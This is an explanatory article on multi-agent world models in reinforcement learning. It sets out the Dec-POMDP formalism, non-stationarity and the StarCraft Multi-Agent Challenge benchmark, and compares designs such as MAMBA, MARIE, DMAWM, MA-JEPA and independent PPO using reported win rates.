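# Multi-agent world models: how learning agents can predict one another and coordinate without a central controller

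## Agents that must predict one another

A multi-agent world model is a learned model that an agent uses to predict what its surroundings, including other agents, will do next. The agent can be a robot, a vehicle or a unit in a computer game. It uses these predictions to plan by comparing the probable results of different actions. Most of the research belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The result of each agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment, and in a decentralised system no central controller issues orders to all of them.

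*Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of two quadcopters carrying a heavy load between them. Each quadcopter's downwash disturbs the other, messages arrive late, and the load stays stable only if both lift in step. Engineers can write rules for these effects by hand, but Cavolowsky argues that this becomes infeasible once conditions change and each machine sees only part of the scene.

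A much smaller case already contains the problem. Two robots, A and B, meet at a doorway one robot wide. Each chooses "go" or "wait" without seeing the other's choice, and the pair receives a single reward:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10 | +10 |
| A waits | +10 | −1 |

A's better action depends on what B will do. Suppose A believes that B will go with probability $p$. Going is then worth $-10p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 20p$ to the team, and waiting is worth $10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$. The two are equal at $p = 11/31$, or about 0.35, so A should go if $p$ is lower than that and wait if it is higher. At $p = 0.5$, for instance, waiting yields 4.5 on average and going yields 0. When the two actions are equally good, A can expect only 2.9 from either, whereas it could always get 10 if it knew B's choice in advance.

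The table also has two perfect solutions with equal rewards, "A goes first" and "B goes first". Each is a convention, meaning a way to coordinate that is as good as the alternatives but works only if all agents follow it.

### What a world model contains

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world and try out actions in those models before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea from Craik to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1990 and 1991. Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. According to the same article, the field has no agreed definition of a world model, and in computer vision the term often means a video generator. The sense that matters for coordination comes from reinforcement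 learning, where a world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation or state, and usually the reward, from the past and the actions taken.

Such a model usually has three parts. An encoder turns what the agent has observed into a compact internal state. A transition model predicts the next internal state from the current one and an action, and a reward predictor estimates the reward. Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, write them as follows (leaving out a goal vector that each part also takes as input):

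$$b_t = \mathcal{B}(o_t), \qquad \tilde b_{t+1} = \mathcal{D}(b_t, a_t), \qquad \tilde r_t = \mathcal{R}(b_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $b_t$ the internal state, and a tilde marks a prediction. At the doorway, $o_t$ might be a camera image with thousands of pixels. A good encoder would keep B's position and speed and drop the colour of the wall. When one observation is not enough, the encoder uses the whole history of observations and actions.

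During training, the learning algorithm encodes the observation that actually followed and measures the squared distance between that encoding and the predicted internal state. It then adds the error in the predicted reward and adjusts the parts to reduce the total. Wang and colleagues sum this error over several steps, giving less weight to later ones.

An agent selects actions from what it has observed by following a rule called the policy, which is separate from the world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maintains this separation strictly and also excludes the reward from the world model. Most of the multi-agent systems, however, include a reward predictor because planning is impossible without one.

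An agent can use a world model in two ways. The first is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, sequences of future steps that the model generates in place of the real environment. Dyna already did this, using what Sutton called hypothetical experience. In a recent multi-agent example, *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), each agent's model predicts the next observation, the reward and whether the episode continues, and the policy learns from these imagined trajectories. Training this way reduces the need for real trials, so a robot could practise ten thousand meetings at the doorway without risking damage from collisions.

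The second use is search at the moment of choice. The method in *MetaMind*, known as model predictive control, draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random and runs each through the transition model for $H$ steps. Each sequence then gets a score:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \mathcal{R}(\tilde b_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + \gamma^H \mathcal{Q}(\tilde b_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

$H$ is the planning horizon, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a learned estimate of the reward that comes after step $H$. The planner shifts its random draws towards the sequences that score well and repeats this a few times. It then carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again at the next step.

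A policy trained on imagined rollouts can act without the world model once training ends, but search needs the model and all its inputs while the agent is acting. By then, an agent in a team may not have access to some of those inputs.

### The formal problem

The standard mathematical description of a team without a central controller is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

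- agents $1, \dots, n$ and a set $S$ of states of the environment;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent, where the choices at one step form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which depend on the actions of all agents;
- one reward $R(s, a)$ for the whole team;
- a set of observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent, with probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid a, s')$;
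- a number of steps $T$, or a discount factor in place of a fixed end.

No agent sees the state. At step $t$, agent $i$ has only its local history $h_i = (o_i^1, a_i^1, \dots, o_i^t)$, so it chooses actions with a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The team seeks the joint policy $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ with the highest expected total reward. With a single agent, the model reduces to a POMDP, and if that agent also sees the state, it reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

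A team's world model is a learned substitute for some of these parts. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines one as a joint model of transitions and shared rewards, plus an observation model for each agent. However, the list above does not include the other agents' policies. With a perfect copy of $P$ and $R$, A would know the consequence of every pair of choices at the doorway but still not know which choice B will make.

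Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is extremely hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of two or more agents, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and the best possible algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. By comparison, exact algorithms take polynomial time for an MDP and exponential time for a POMDP. The standard reference is the 2002 journal version by Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein; the paper cited here is the conference version, which went online later.

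The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues start with the puzzle of filling an $n \times n$ grid with tiles, subject to rules about which tiles may lie side by side, and turn it into a game for two agents. The environment draws two positions in the grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent then chooses a tile. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same legal filling. Since neither agent sees the other's position, they can be sure of avoiding the loss only if both follow the same complete legal filling, fixed in advance. Describing a position takes few bits, so a short game can require a huge plan. For a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, revealing the positions takes 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million cells.

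Even tiny problems have enormous numbers of policies. An agent with two possible observations and two actions can meet 62 observation histories in five steps, so it has $2^{62}$ deterministic policies, and two such agents have $2^{124}$ joint policies, about $2 \times 10^{37}$. A single agent in a POMDP can avoid much of this by compressing its history into a belief, a probability distribution over states. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that a single estimate of this kind is not generally available in a Dec-POMDP. To act optimally, A needs beliefs about the doorway, what B has seen, and what B will do in response.

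These are worst cases, and some restrictions make the problem much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers teams whose combined observations reveal the full state. If each agent's actions and observations also have no effect on the others', the problem is only NP-complete. The doorway example doesn't meet this independence condition, because whether A gets through depends on B, so it is easy only because it is small.

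### How other agents change the environment

From A's position, B is part of the environment. The transition probabilities that A experiences are an average over what B might do:

$$P_A(s' \mid s, h_A, a_A) = \sum_{h_B} \Pr(h_B \mid s, h_A) \sum_{a_B} \pi_B(a_B \mid h_B)\, P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B)$$

The right-hand side averages over the histories B may have had, the actions B's policy would choose after each one, and the physical results of the two agents' combined actions. As long as $\pi_B$ stays fixed, so does this average, and A faces a single-agent problem, however complicated B may be.

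Learning agents change their policies as they learn. Suppose B goes 20% of the time. If A goes, it gets through in 80% of meetings and the team earns 6 on average. B then learns to go 70% of the time. If A goes now, it gets through in only 30% of meetings and the team loses 4 on average. A would do better to wait, which earns the team 6.7 on average. The door and the motors work as before, but a world model that A fitted to the earlier meetings is now wrong. This problem is called non-stationarity, because from one agent's viewpoint the environment changes when the other agents change their policies.

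Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action, at which time, produced a shared reward. When both robots go and the team loses 10, each receives the same reward of −10, so neither can tell from the reward alone which of them should have waited.

Agents that can pool information while they learn avoid part of the difficulty. The term $P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B)$ contains no policy, so a model that takes both actions as inputs stays valid when B's policy changes. Agents often learn in a simulator or a laboratory, where a program can record everything, and researchers use this in a general scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm has access to the true state and to every agent's history, but each finished policy may use only its own agent's history. At the door, A therefore still lacks B's action and has to predict it or follow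 a policy that already allows for it.

### Collective awareness

Some researchers say that a coordinated group needs collective awareness, a term with no settled meaning. For *The Landscape of Collective Awareness in multi-robot systems*, Fernandez-Cortizas, Perez-Saura and colleagues (2024) searched a database for work on awareness in robots. They found up to 517 publications from 1992 onwards, and report that most of those that use the term never define it. Their own definition has three conditions: each agent has some awareness of itself, its surroundings and its goal; the agents can communicate; and the system combines their information into knowledge that improves the system. A swarm of simple robots meets this definition only in part, because each robot knows so little of the whole. The European project EMERGE, described in *Awareness in robotics* (2024), likewise aims to harmonise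 the local states of many simple agents into one global awareness.

Both accounts treat awareness as a property of the group, but Wang and colleagues treat it as a property of each agent. Without exchanging messages, each agent estimates the goals and beliefs of those around it from their visible behaviour and merges the estimates into what Wang and colleagues call a collective belief. This second sense is the useful one for questions of prediction, because it makes collective awareness an agent's working estimate of what the members of its group believe, want and will do, and we can ask whether that estimate is accurate.

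*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as the capability to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action. It recommends the term partly because researchers can use it to compare artificial systems without settling whether any of them has conscious experiences.

### The usual test

Much of the evidence about multi-agent world models comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of computer-game battles. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019) built it from the strategy game StarCraft II, leaving out the economy and base-building and keeping the control of individual units in a fight. It has 14 scenarios, from two units against one enemy to 27 against 30. Each allied unit is a separate agent with a sight range of nine and a shooting range of six, and it cannot distinguish a teammate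 out of sight from a dead one. The game's built-in program controls the enemy with hand-written rules. The score is the win rate, the share of battles won, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a loss.

The battles do reward coordination. Units win by concentrating fire on one enemy after another, but they waste shots if too many aim at a target that is about to die. *MA-JEPA* (2026) introduces a world model of this kind. It notes that a unit's own action does not in general determine whether its target survives, because that depends on who else is firing, so the model takes the joint action as input during training.

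A win rate measures how often a trained team beats a scripted opponent on a given map, and comparing two teams' win rates is fair only if both had the same amount of training. A higher win rate doesn't show that the agents predicted one another. The original maps fix the types of unit and their starting positions, and Benjamin Ellis and colleagues found in 2023 that a team can win many of them by replaying a memorised sequence of moves, without using its observations. They responded with SMACv2, which draws the make-up of the team and the starting positions at random for each battle, as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

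In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with two standard algorithms on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. They compared policies that have a memory with policies that react only to the current observation. Memory reliably improved performance in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, though it helped on all the StarCraft-style maps, nine older and three newer. This is consistent with the finding of Ellis and colleagues, because an agent may need memory only to keep its place in a fixed sequence.

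Tessera and colleagues also tested whether one agent's history helps predict another agent's action beyond what the other agent's own history reveals. It did on six of the nine older StarCraft-style maps and two of the three newer ones. On the remaining maps, the trained teams showed no detectable link, so a good score there is weak evidence that agents track each other's private information. The measurements capture statistical dependence, not causation, and they describe what only two algorithms learned. Another algorithm might coordinate differently on the same map. SMAC also trains and tests the same team together, so its win rates don't show how well the agents would work with unfamiliar teammates.

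### Four views of coordination

Researchers disagree about where A's prediction of B should come from, or whether A needs an explicit one. Their answers fall into four broad views:

- Train on joint information, then let each agent act alone: a training program fits a model that takes the actions of the whole team as input, as in *MA-JEPA*, and afterwards each agent follows a policy that runs on its own local history.
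- Let each agent learn the others as part of its surroundings: A's model predicts what will follow from each of A's own actions, with B's usual behaviour folded into the prediction, an approach close to that of *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026), where each agent queries its model from its local history alone.
- Infer what others want and believe from what they do: A watches B's movements, estimates the goal and beliefs behind them, and predicts B's next action from that estimate, as Wang and colleagues propose.
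- Let agents exchange messages and plans: B sends A information about what it sees or intends, and A's world model takes the message as a further input, as in *Dreamer-CPC*.

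## First view: train on joint information, then let each agent act alone

What happens to a team depends on what all its members do. Suppose an enemy unit in a StarCraft battle has 10 health points left and each hit removes 6. Agent A fires at it, so the enemy dies only if agent B fires too. If B fired in half of the recorded battles, a model that takes only A's action as input can do no better than predict a 50% chance of survival. Its average squared error stays at 0.25 however much data it is trained on. A model that takes both actions as input can get every case right.

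Separate models also produce imagined rollouts that contradict each other. When both units fire, A's model and B's model each draw "dead" or "alive" with equal probability, so half of the time the enemy is dead for one unit and alive for the other. Agents trained on these rollouts have difficulty learning to concentrate their fire.

Agents can pool information easily in a simulator, but doing so is much harder once training ends. A controller that chose actions for the whole team would need a fast link to every agent, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions.

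This view therefore applies centralised training with decentralised execution to the world model. But a policy trained on internal states that contain the whole team's information can come to depend on that information, part of which is missing when each agent acts alone. The designs since 2022 differ mainly in how they prevent this.

### From messages to reconstructed observations

Egorov and Shpilman (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented MAMBA as the first world model for teams of any size. They built it on DreamerV2, a single-agent system that learned its policy from imagined rollouts. Each agent $i$ kept a memory $h^i$, which it updated from the previous internal states and actions of the whole team:

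$$h^i_t = f(h^i_{t-1}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}, \mathbf{a}_{t-1})$$

The bold letters stand for the values of all agents. The agent then combined this memory with its own observation to infer its new internal state $z^i_t$, and the policy used that state to choose an action. Other parts of the model predicted the agent's observation, its reward and whether the episode would continue.

Imagined rollouts also helped with non-stationarity, because MAMBA took only their starting points from its records and generated the rest under the agents' current policies. Egorov and Shpilman reported good performance on SMAC and on Flatland, a railway traffic simulation, with up to ten times fewer real interactions than model-free methods, which learn without a world model.

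However, the formula above requires the other agents' states and actions at every step. MAMBA's agents therefore had to keep sending short discrete messages, at least to their neighbours, while they acted. Without these messages, an agent could not update the state its policy used.

MARIE, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues introduced in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (2024), removed the messages. Its encoder turned each observation into a few tokens, each the number of an entry in a learned codebook. An agent's past became a string of observation tokens and actions, and a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicted the next tokens. All agents shared this Transformer, but it processed each agent's string separately, so the string did not get longer as the team grew.

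A string with only one agent's actions has the weakness described at the start of this section. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a Perceiver, a network that condenses a long input into a short one. At every step it took in the tokens and actions of the whole team and returned one summary vector $e^i$ for each agent. With eight agents and 16 tokens per observation, for instance, it would condense 136 inputs into eight vectors. The Transformer then predicted agent $i$'s next tokens $x^i_{t+1}$ from the distribution

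$$p(x^i_{t+1} \mid x^i_{\le t},\, a^i_{\le t},\, e^i_{\le t})$$

The tokens $x^i$ and actions $a^i$ are the agent's own, and the rest of the team enters only through $e^i$.

During imagination, a decoder turned the predicted tokens back into an ordinary observation, and the policy chose its action from this reconstruction, without using the summaries or the Transformer's internal states. Only the critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, also received the other agents' observations. After training, each agent could act without the world model.

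This solution has drawbacks. The policy, as Zhang and colleagues define it, receives only the current observation, although memory helped on every StarCraft-style map that Tessera and colleagues tried. The encoder and decoder also have to preserve details that matter for rebuilding an observation but not for choosing an action.

Zhang and colleagues tested MARIE on 13 SMAC maps, training four times per map from different random seeds. They allowed 100,000 steps of real play on the easy maps, 200,000 on the hard ones and 400,000 on the hardest. MARIE's median win rate was higher than MAMBA's on 12 of the 13 maps. On 3s_vs_5z, where three ranged units face five melee units, MARIE won 88.6% of its games and MAMBA 10.5%, although MARIE's win rate had a standard deviation of 38.8 points across its four runs. The exception was MMM, a battle between mixed armies, where MARIE won 25.0% and MAMBA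 45.0%.

They tested whether pooling helps by running ablations, experiments in which they removed or replaced one part of the system. Without the Perceiver, MARIE did about as well as before on a map with three agents but clearly worse with larger teams. They also tried a fully centralised model that predicted the whole team's joint trajectory. It kept up with MARIE when there were two agents but learned much more slowly when there were more than three. It also had at least four times as many parameters and took more than twice as long to train. Pooled information was therefore useful only when the model didn't have to predict the entire team all at once.

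Later Transformer designs varied the same scheme. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) added a module that predicts teammates' actions. Zhang, Bai and Zhang, two of whom helped develop MARIE, questioned its local dynamics in *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*. They call decentralised modelling of this kind the predominant approach but list a mismatch in the estimated transitions among its limitations. Their alternative, DIMA, takes in the agents' actions one after another, each one reducing the uncertainty about the next state. They liken this to a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. They report higher returns than earlier world models on two sets of simulated robot-control tasks.

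### Keeping the agents' internal states separate

MARIE's policy did not use an internal state, and MAMBA's policy needed messages to maintain one. In *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026) want a policy that uses an internal state but doesn't need messages. They argue that this is hard because a model that combines information from several agents often creates spurious correlations between the agents' internal states.

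If A sees an enemy that B cannot see, a joint model may include this enemy in B's internal state as well as A's. In imagined battles, B then learns to retreat whenever A spots an enemy. In a real battle, B builds its state from its own observations, which contain no sign of the enemy, so it stays where it is. B's policy has learned to rely on a correlation between the two states that the joint model created.

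Their model, DMAWM, consists of independent agent modules and a shared environment module. During real play, each agent module works only from local information. Given the agents' local histories $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the probability of a combination of internal states is therefore a simple product:

$$q(z^1, \dots, z^n \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(z^i \mid h_i)$$

The environment module generates the imagined rollouts and is trained to reproduce this separated structure. Agents can still influence one another through events. For example, if A destroys an enemy in B's view, B's state should change. Xue and colleagues report that DMAWM learns faster and performs better in the end than earlier methods, whether or not those methods use world models.

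### How MA-JEPA imagines the next step

The most recent of these designs, *MA-JEPA*, uses its joint model to predict only what each agent will observe, in encoded form. Each agent's own local model then infers the internal state, just as it does in real play. In DMAWM, by contrast, the environment module generates the agents' next internal states, and training aligns them with the states that agents would infer locally.

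During real play, each agent goes through four steps:

1. An encoder $E$ turns the agent's observation $o^i_t$ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
2. A Transformer condenses the agent's earlier internal states and actions into a history state $h^i_t$.
3. An inference network $q$ combines the history state with the embedding and draws a latent state $z^i_t$.
4. The policy chooses an action from $h^i_t$ and $z^i_t$, which together form the agent's local state.

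All agents use copies of the same networks, but each keeps its own history. None of the four steps requires anything from a teammate.

In an imagined battle there is no real observation to encode. Each agent still chooses an action from its local state and advances its history state. A joint predictor then takes the local states and actions of all agents and outputs, for each of them, a predicted embedding $\hat e^i_{t+1}$ of its next observation. The inference network uses this prediction where it would otherwise use the encoder's output:

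$$\text{real play: } z^i_{t+1} \sim q(\cdot \mid h^i_{t+1}, E(o^i_{t+1})) \qquad \text{imagination: } \hat z^i_{t+1} \sim q(\cdot \mid \hat h^i_{t+1}, \hat e^i_{t+1})$$

Suppose A goes through the doorway and B waits. For A, the joint predictor would output an encoded view of a clear passage, and for B, an encoded view of A driving through. If both go, both views would show a collision. Each robot's local model then updates its state from its own view. The views depend on both robots' actions, but the policy trains on the same kind of local state it will have when each robot acts alone.

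The joint model also predicts the reward and whether the battle continues. A central critic with access to all local states uses these predictions to evaluate the agents' choices. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation and lasts five steps. After training, the agents act without the joint model or the critic.

The name refers to a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns by predicting the embedding of an observation instead of the observation itself. It needs no decoder, so it can ignore details that would help only with reconstruction. However, the encoder can collapse, giving every observation the same embedding, which is easy to predict but contains no information about the observation. MA-JEPA counters this by taking its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder and by adding a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out.

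The complete training loss of the world model is

$$L = L_{\text{local}} + L_{\text{joint}} + 2L_{\text{multi}} + 0.1L_{\text{action}} + L_{\text{self}}$$

- $L_{\text{local}}$ compares the target embedding with two predictions, one from the agent's full local state and one from its history state alone. It includes the spreading penalty and the error in predicting which actions are legal. A further term pulls together the latent state that the history leads the agent to expect and the one it infers after the observation.
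- $L_{\text{joint}}$ contains the error in the joint predictor's next embeddings, together with errors in the predicted reward, the end of the battle, the survival of each unit and the legal actions. A small term also compares the latent states that the inference network derives from real and predicted embeddings.
- $L_{\text{multi}}$ is the error in embeddings that the model predicts directly for one, two, four and eight steps ahead.
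- $L_{\text{action}}$ requires the prediction for the action an agent really took to be closer to the recorded future, by a set margin, than the prediction for any legal alternative.
- $L_{\text{self}}$ is the error that builds up when the joint model runs on its own outputs for five steps, as it must during imagination.

These terms reduce the difference between real and imagined inputs, but they don't guarantee that the two have the same distribution. $L_{\text{action}}$ also pushes the predictions for two actions apart even when the actions would have had the same result.

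*MA-JEPA* includes a proof that, in an idealised case, predicting embeddings is enough to recover the physical state of the world. If the states follow a normal distribution and change linearly with normally distributed noise, the best normalised encoder reproduces the true state up to a rotation or reflection. This result motivates the method but does not guarantee that it recovers the state in practice, because the theorem assumes that the team's actions are independent of the state, whereas trained agents choose actions based on what they observe. The theorem also concerns a single encoder for the team's joint observation, while MA-JEPA encodes each agent's observation separately.

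### Results on eight battles

The MA-JEPA paper compares its method with DMAWM and three model-free methods, MAPPO, QMIX and MAT, on eight SMAC maps. It reports its own runs of all four competitors, and every method had the same number of real steps on each map. The table shows mean win rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. Each mean covers up to three training runs, each tested in 100 battles.

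| Map | Battle | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 units against a fixed turret | 100,000 | 97.3 (2.5) | 95.7 (5.9) | 100.0 (0.0), MAPPO |
| 2s3z | 5 against 5, two types of unit | 100,000 | 78.7 (14.5) | 88.0 (7.0) | 31.3 (24.5), QMIX |
| 8m | 8 against 8, one type of unit | 100,000 | 92.0 (1.0) | 92.0 (4.6) | 83.0 (10.1), QMIX |
| MMM | 10 against 10, three types of unit | 100,000 | 91.0 (3.0) | 90.0 (4.6) | 20.7 (17.0), MAPPO |
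| so_many_baneling | 7 against 32 exploding units | 100,000 | 95.0 (6.1) | 99.5 (0.7) | 77.0 (7.2), MAPPO |
| 3s_vs_4z | 3 ranged units against 4 melee units | 100,000 | 74.0 (7.5) | 95.7 (2.3) | 0.0, all three |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 large units against 64 small ones | 200,000 | 78.3 (9.5) | 75.3 (8.9) | 0.0, all three |
| corridor | 6 against 24 | 400,000 | 66.0 (3.5) | 50.0 (44.9) | 0.0, all three |

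The clearest result is that both world models outperformed model-free learning when real experience was scarce. On the last three maps, no model-free method won a single test battle, though these methods might learn the maps with larger budgets. The budgets count only real steps, not imagined ones, so methods with equal budgets may have used different amounts of computing.

The two world models perform about equally. MA-JEPA has the higher mean on four maps, DMAWM on three, and they tie on 8m. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. MA-JEPA leads by 16 points on corridor because it learned the map reliably, while DMAWM's standard deviation there is so large that at least one of its runs must have won fewer than a fifth of its battles.

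MA-JEPA loses by almost 22 points on 3s_vs_4z, and its designers report similarly weak results on 3s_vs_5z, which is not in the table. To win these battles, a ranged unit has to repeatedly approach, shoot and retreat before the enemy can strike. The designers suspect that this cycle lasts longer than the five steps MA-JEPA imagines and that the model's internal states don't capture the pattern consistently. The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because DMAWM imagined only four steps in the same comparison and won 95.7%.

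The ablations tested the effect of letting errors in the joint model also adjust the local networks that supply its inputs. The designers switched two such training signals on and off, one from errors in predicted outcomes such as reward and survival, and the other from errors in predicted embeddings. Across three maps, the average win rate was 77.0% with both signals, 71.1% without the embedding signal, 69.8% without the outcome signal and 73.9% with neither. The best choice varied by map. Removing the embedding signal lowered the win rate on 2s3z and raised it on 3s_vs_4z, while removing the outcome signal had the opposite effects. Every version kept the joint predictor, so these experiments do not measure how much the team gains from joint information. MARIE's runs without the Perceiver come closer to measuring that.

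There is also no direct comparison between MA-JEPA and MARIE. On 2c_vs_64zg, MARIE won 23.6% of games with the same 200,000 steps, far below the 78.3% in the table, but scores from different studies are a poor basis for ranking methods. On MMM, for example, MARIE won 25.0% in its developers' runs and 83.2% in those of Wang and colleagues, both after 100,000 steps.

### Planning after training

Wang and colleagues object that world models of this type are of little use once the agents act alone. The models need joint information that the agents no longer have, so an agent cannot easily use the models to look ahead and compare plans.

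The objection holds for MA-JEPA. To choose between "go" and "wait" at the doorway by searching through possible futures, A would have to give the joint predictor B's local state and action. All agents share one policy, so A has a copy of B's policy. But A doesn't have the local state that B's policy takes as input, and MA-JEPA has no network for estimating it. A couldn't search with the local model instead, because that model only predicts A's next latent state from A's own history. Only the joint model predicts rewards, which A would need to score possible futures.

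What A does have is a local state that summarises its own history and a policy that practised against a model of the whole team. This is a partial reply to the objection, because much of the work of planning took place during training and the policy contains the result. It can be enough for coordination. If two robots with the same policy have identical local states, each must go with the same probability $p$, and the team earns on average

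$$-10p^2 + 20p(1-p) - (1-p)^2 = -31p^2 + 22p - 1$$

The maximum is about 2.9, at $p = 11/31$. But if one robot comes from the north and the other from the south, their local states differ, so training can settle on a convention such as "the robot from the north goes first". The team then earns 10 every time. Neither robot needs to predict the other at the door, because training has already coordinated their choices.

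Planning while acting matters more when the real situation differs from training. Wang and colleagues compared MARIE, whose agents don't plan while acting, with their own planning agent. With unchanged teams, MARIE came within about eight points of the planning agent on all 13 maps and beat it on four. But a fixed policy cannot replan when circumstances change, and MARIE did much worse after the researchers replaced one of its teammates.

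Training on joint information also requires someone who can record what every agent observes and does. A company that builds a whole fleet of robots can do this. This is harder when the agents belong to different owners, and Egorov and Shpilman point out that agents whose goals partly conflict may not share their information. If A and B come from rival manufacturers and first meet at the door, there may be no joint record to train them on.

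## Second view: let each agent learn the others as part of its surroundings

Robots from rival manufacturers may have no joint record to train on, but each can keep its own. Robot A can log what it saw at every doorway, what it did and what happened next. A world model trained on this log predicts the consequences of A's actions, which already reflect other robots' habits. If robots that approach fast usually go first, the model learns to expect a blocked door when another robot approaches fast, just as it might learn to expect a longer stopping distance on a wet floor.

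Agent A can treat other agents as one more source of uncertainty, so it doesn't need a separate model of their minds. Anything in B's behaviour that matters to A will affect A's observations or rewards, so a good enough predictor should capture it. The approach also scales well, because no model has to represent the whole team. An agent with ten actions compares only those ten, however many teammates it has.

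A estimates the average transition probabilities $P_A(s' \mid s, h_A, a_A)$ directly from experience, without working out B's possible histories or policy. This works as long as B's policy stays fixed or changes slowly enough for A's model to follow.

### Independent learning in StarCraft

In independent learning, which is older than multi-agent world models, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Ming Tan compared independent and cooperating learners in 1993 and concluded that sharing policies or experience generally helped, but that sharing extra sensory information could interfere with learning.

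By 2020, most new methods for cooperative teams used the whole team's information during training. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, asked whether this was necessary. They gave each agent a policy and a critic that used only local observations, and trained both with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm. PPO limits how far a policy moves in one update. It maximises the average of

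$$\min\big(r\,D,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,D\big), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

where $D$ estimates how much better the action $a$ turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps $r$ between 0.8 and 1.2. If B goes through the door 20% of the time and going turns out well, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 24%. A's experience of B therefore goes out of date more slowly.

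To the researchers' surprise, independent PPO reached a median win rate of 80% on the SMAC map corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z after 10 million steps. MAPPO, which uses the same algorithm but gives its critic the full state, had scored 0%, 9% and 80% in another group's experiments. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own critic the full state, their agents also did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. Without clipping, the agents performed poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate.

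The agents were not completely independent, however, because they shared network parameters. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found a game in which the method failed, a stag hunt with a penalty for attacking the prey alone. Suppose the team gets +10 if agents A and B both strike, −2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Early in training, B strikes at random 10% of the time. On average, the team then gets $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ if A strikes and $-0.1 \times 2 = -0.2$ if A holds back. A therefore learns to hold back, and so does B for the same reason. Neither can tell that the losses came from the other's random exploration and not from the game itself.

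Later benchmarks weakened the conclusion, because a memorised sequence of moves can win many of the original maps. A high win rate there need not mean that an independent learner had learned to predict anyone. But in *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity number and the time step. These agents failed to learn a good policy on four maps, including all three on which independent PPO had beaten MAPPO, so memorised moves cannot explain independent PPO's best results.

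A more serious problem is that units on the original maps see so far that they share most of the relevant information. Independent PPO had the lead on those maps, but it performed almost identically to MAPPO on SMACv2, where team make-up and starting positions vary. Ellis and colleagues then made a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it. MAPPO and QMIX, which both train on the full state, struggled to reach even modest win rates. Ellis and colleagues did not report results for independent PPO in this version, where the lack of joint information should matter most.

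Tessera and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, independent PPO and MAPPO, and report that the agents often coordinated by matching actions at the same moment and responded little to what a teammate had done earlier. Fixed conventions can produce this pattern, and they tend to fail with a different partner.

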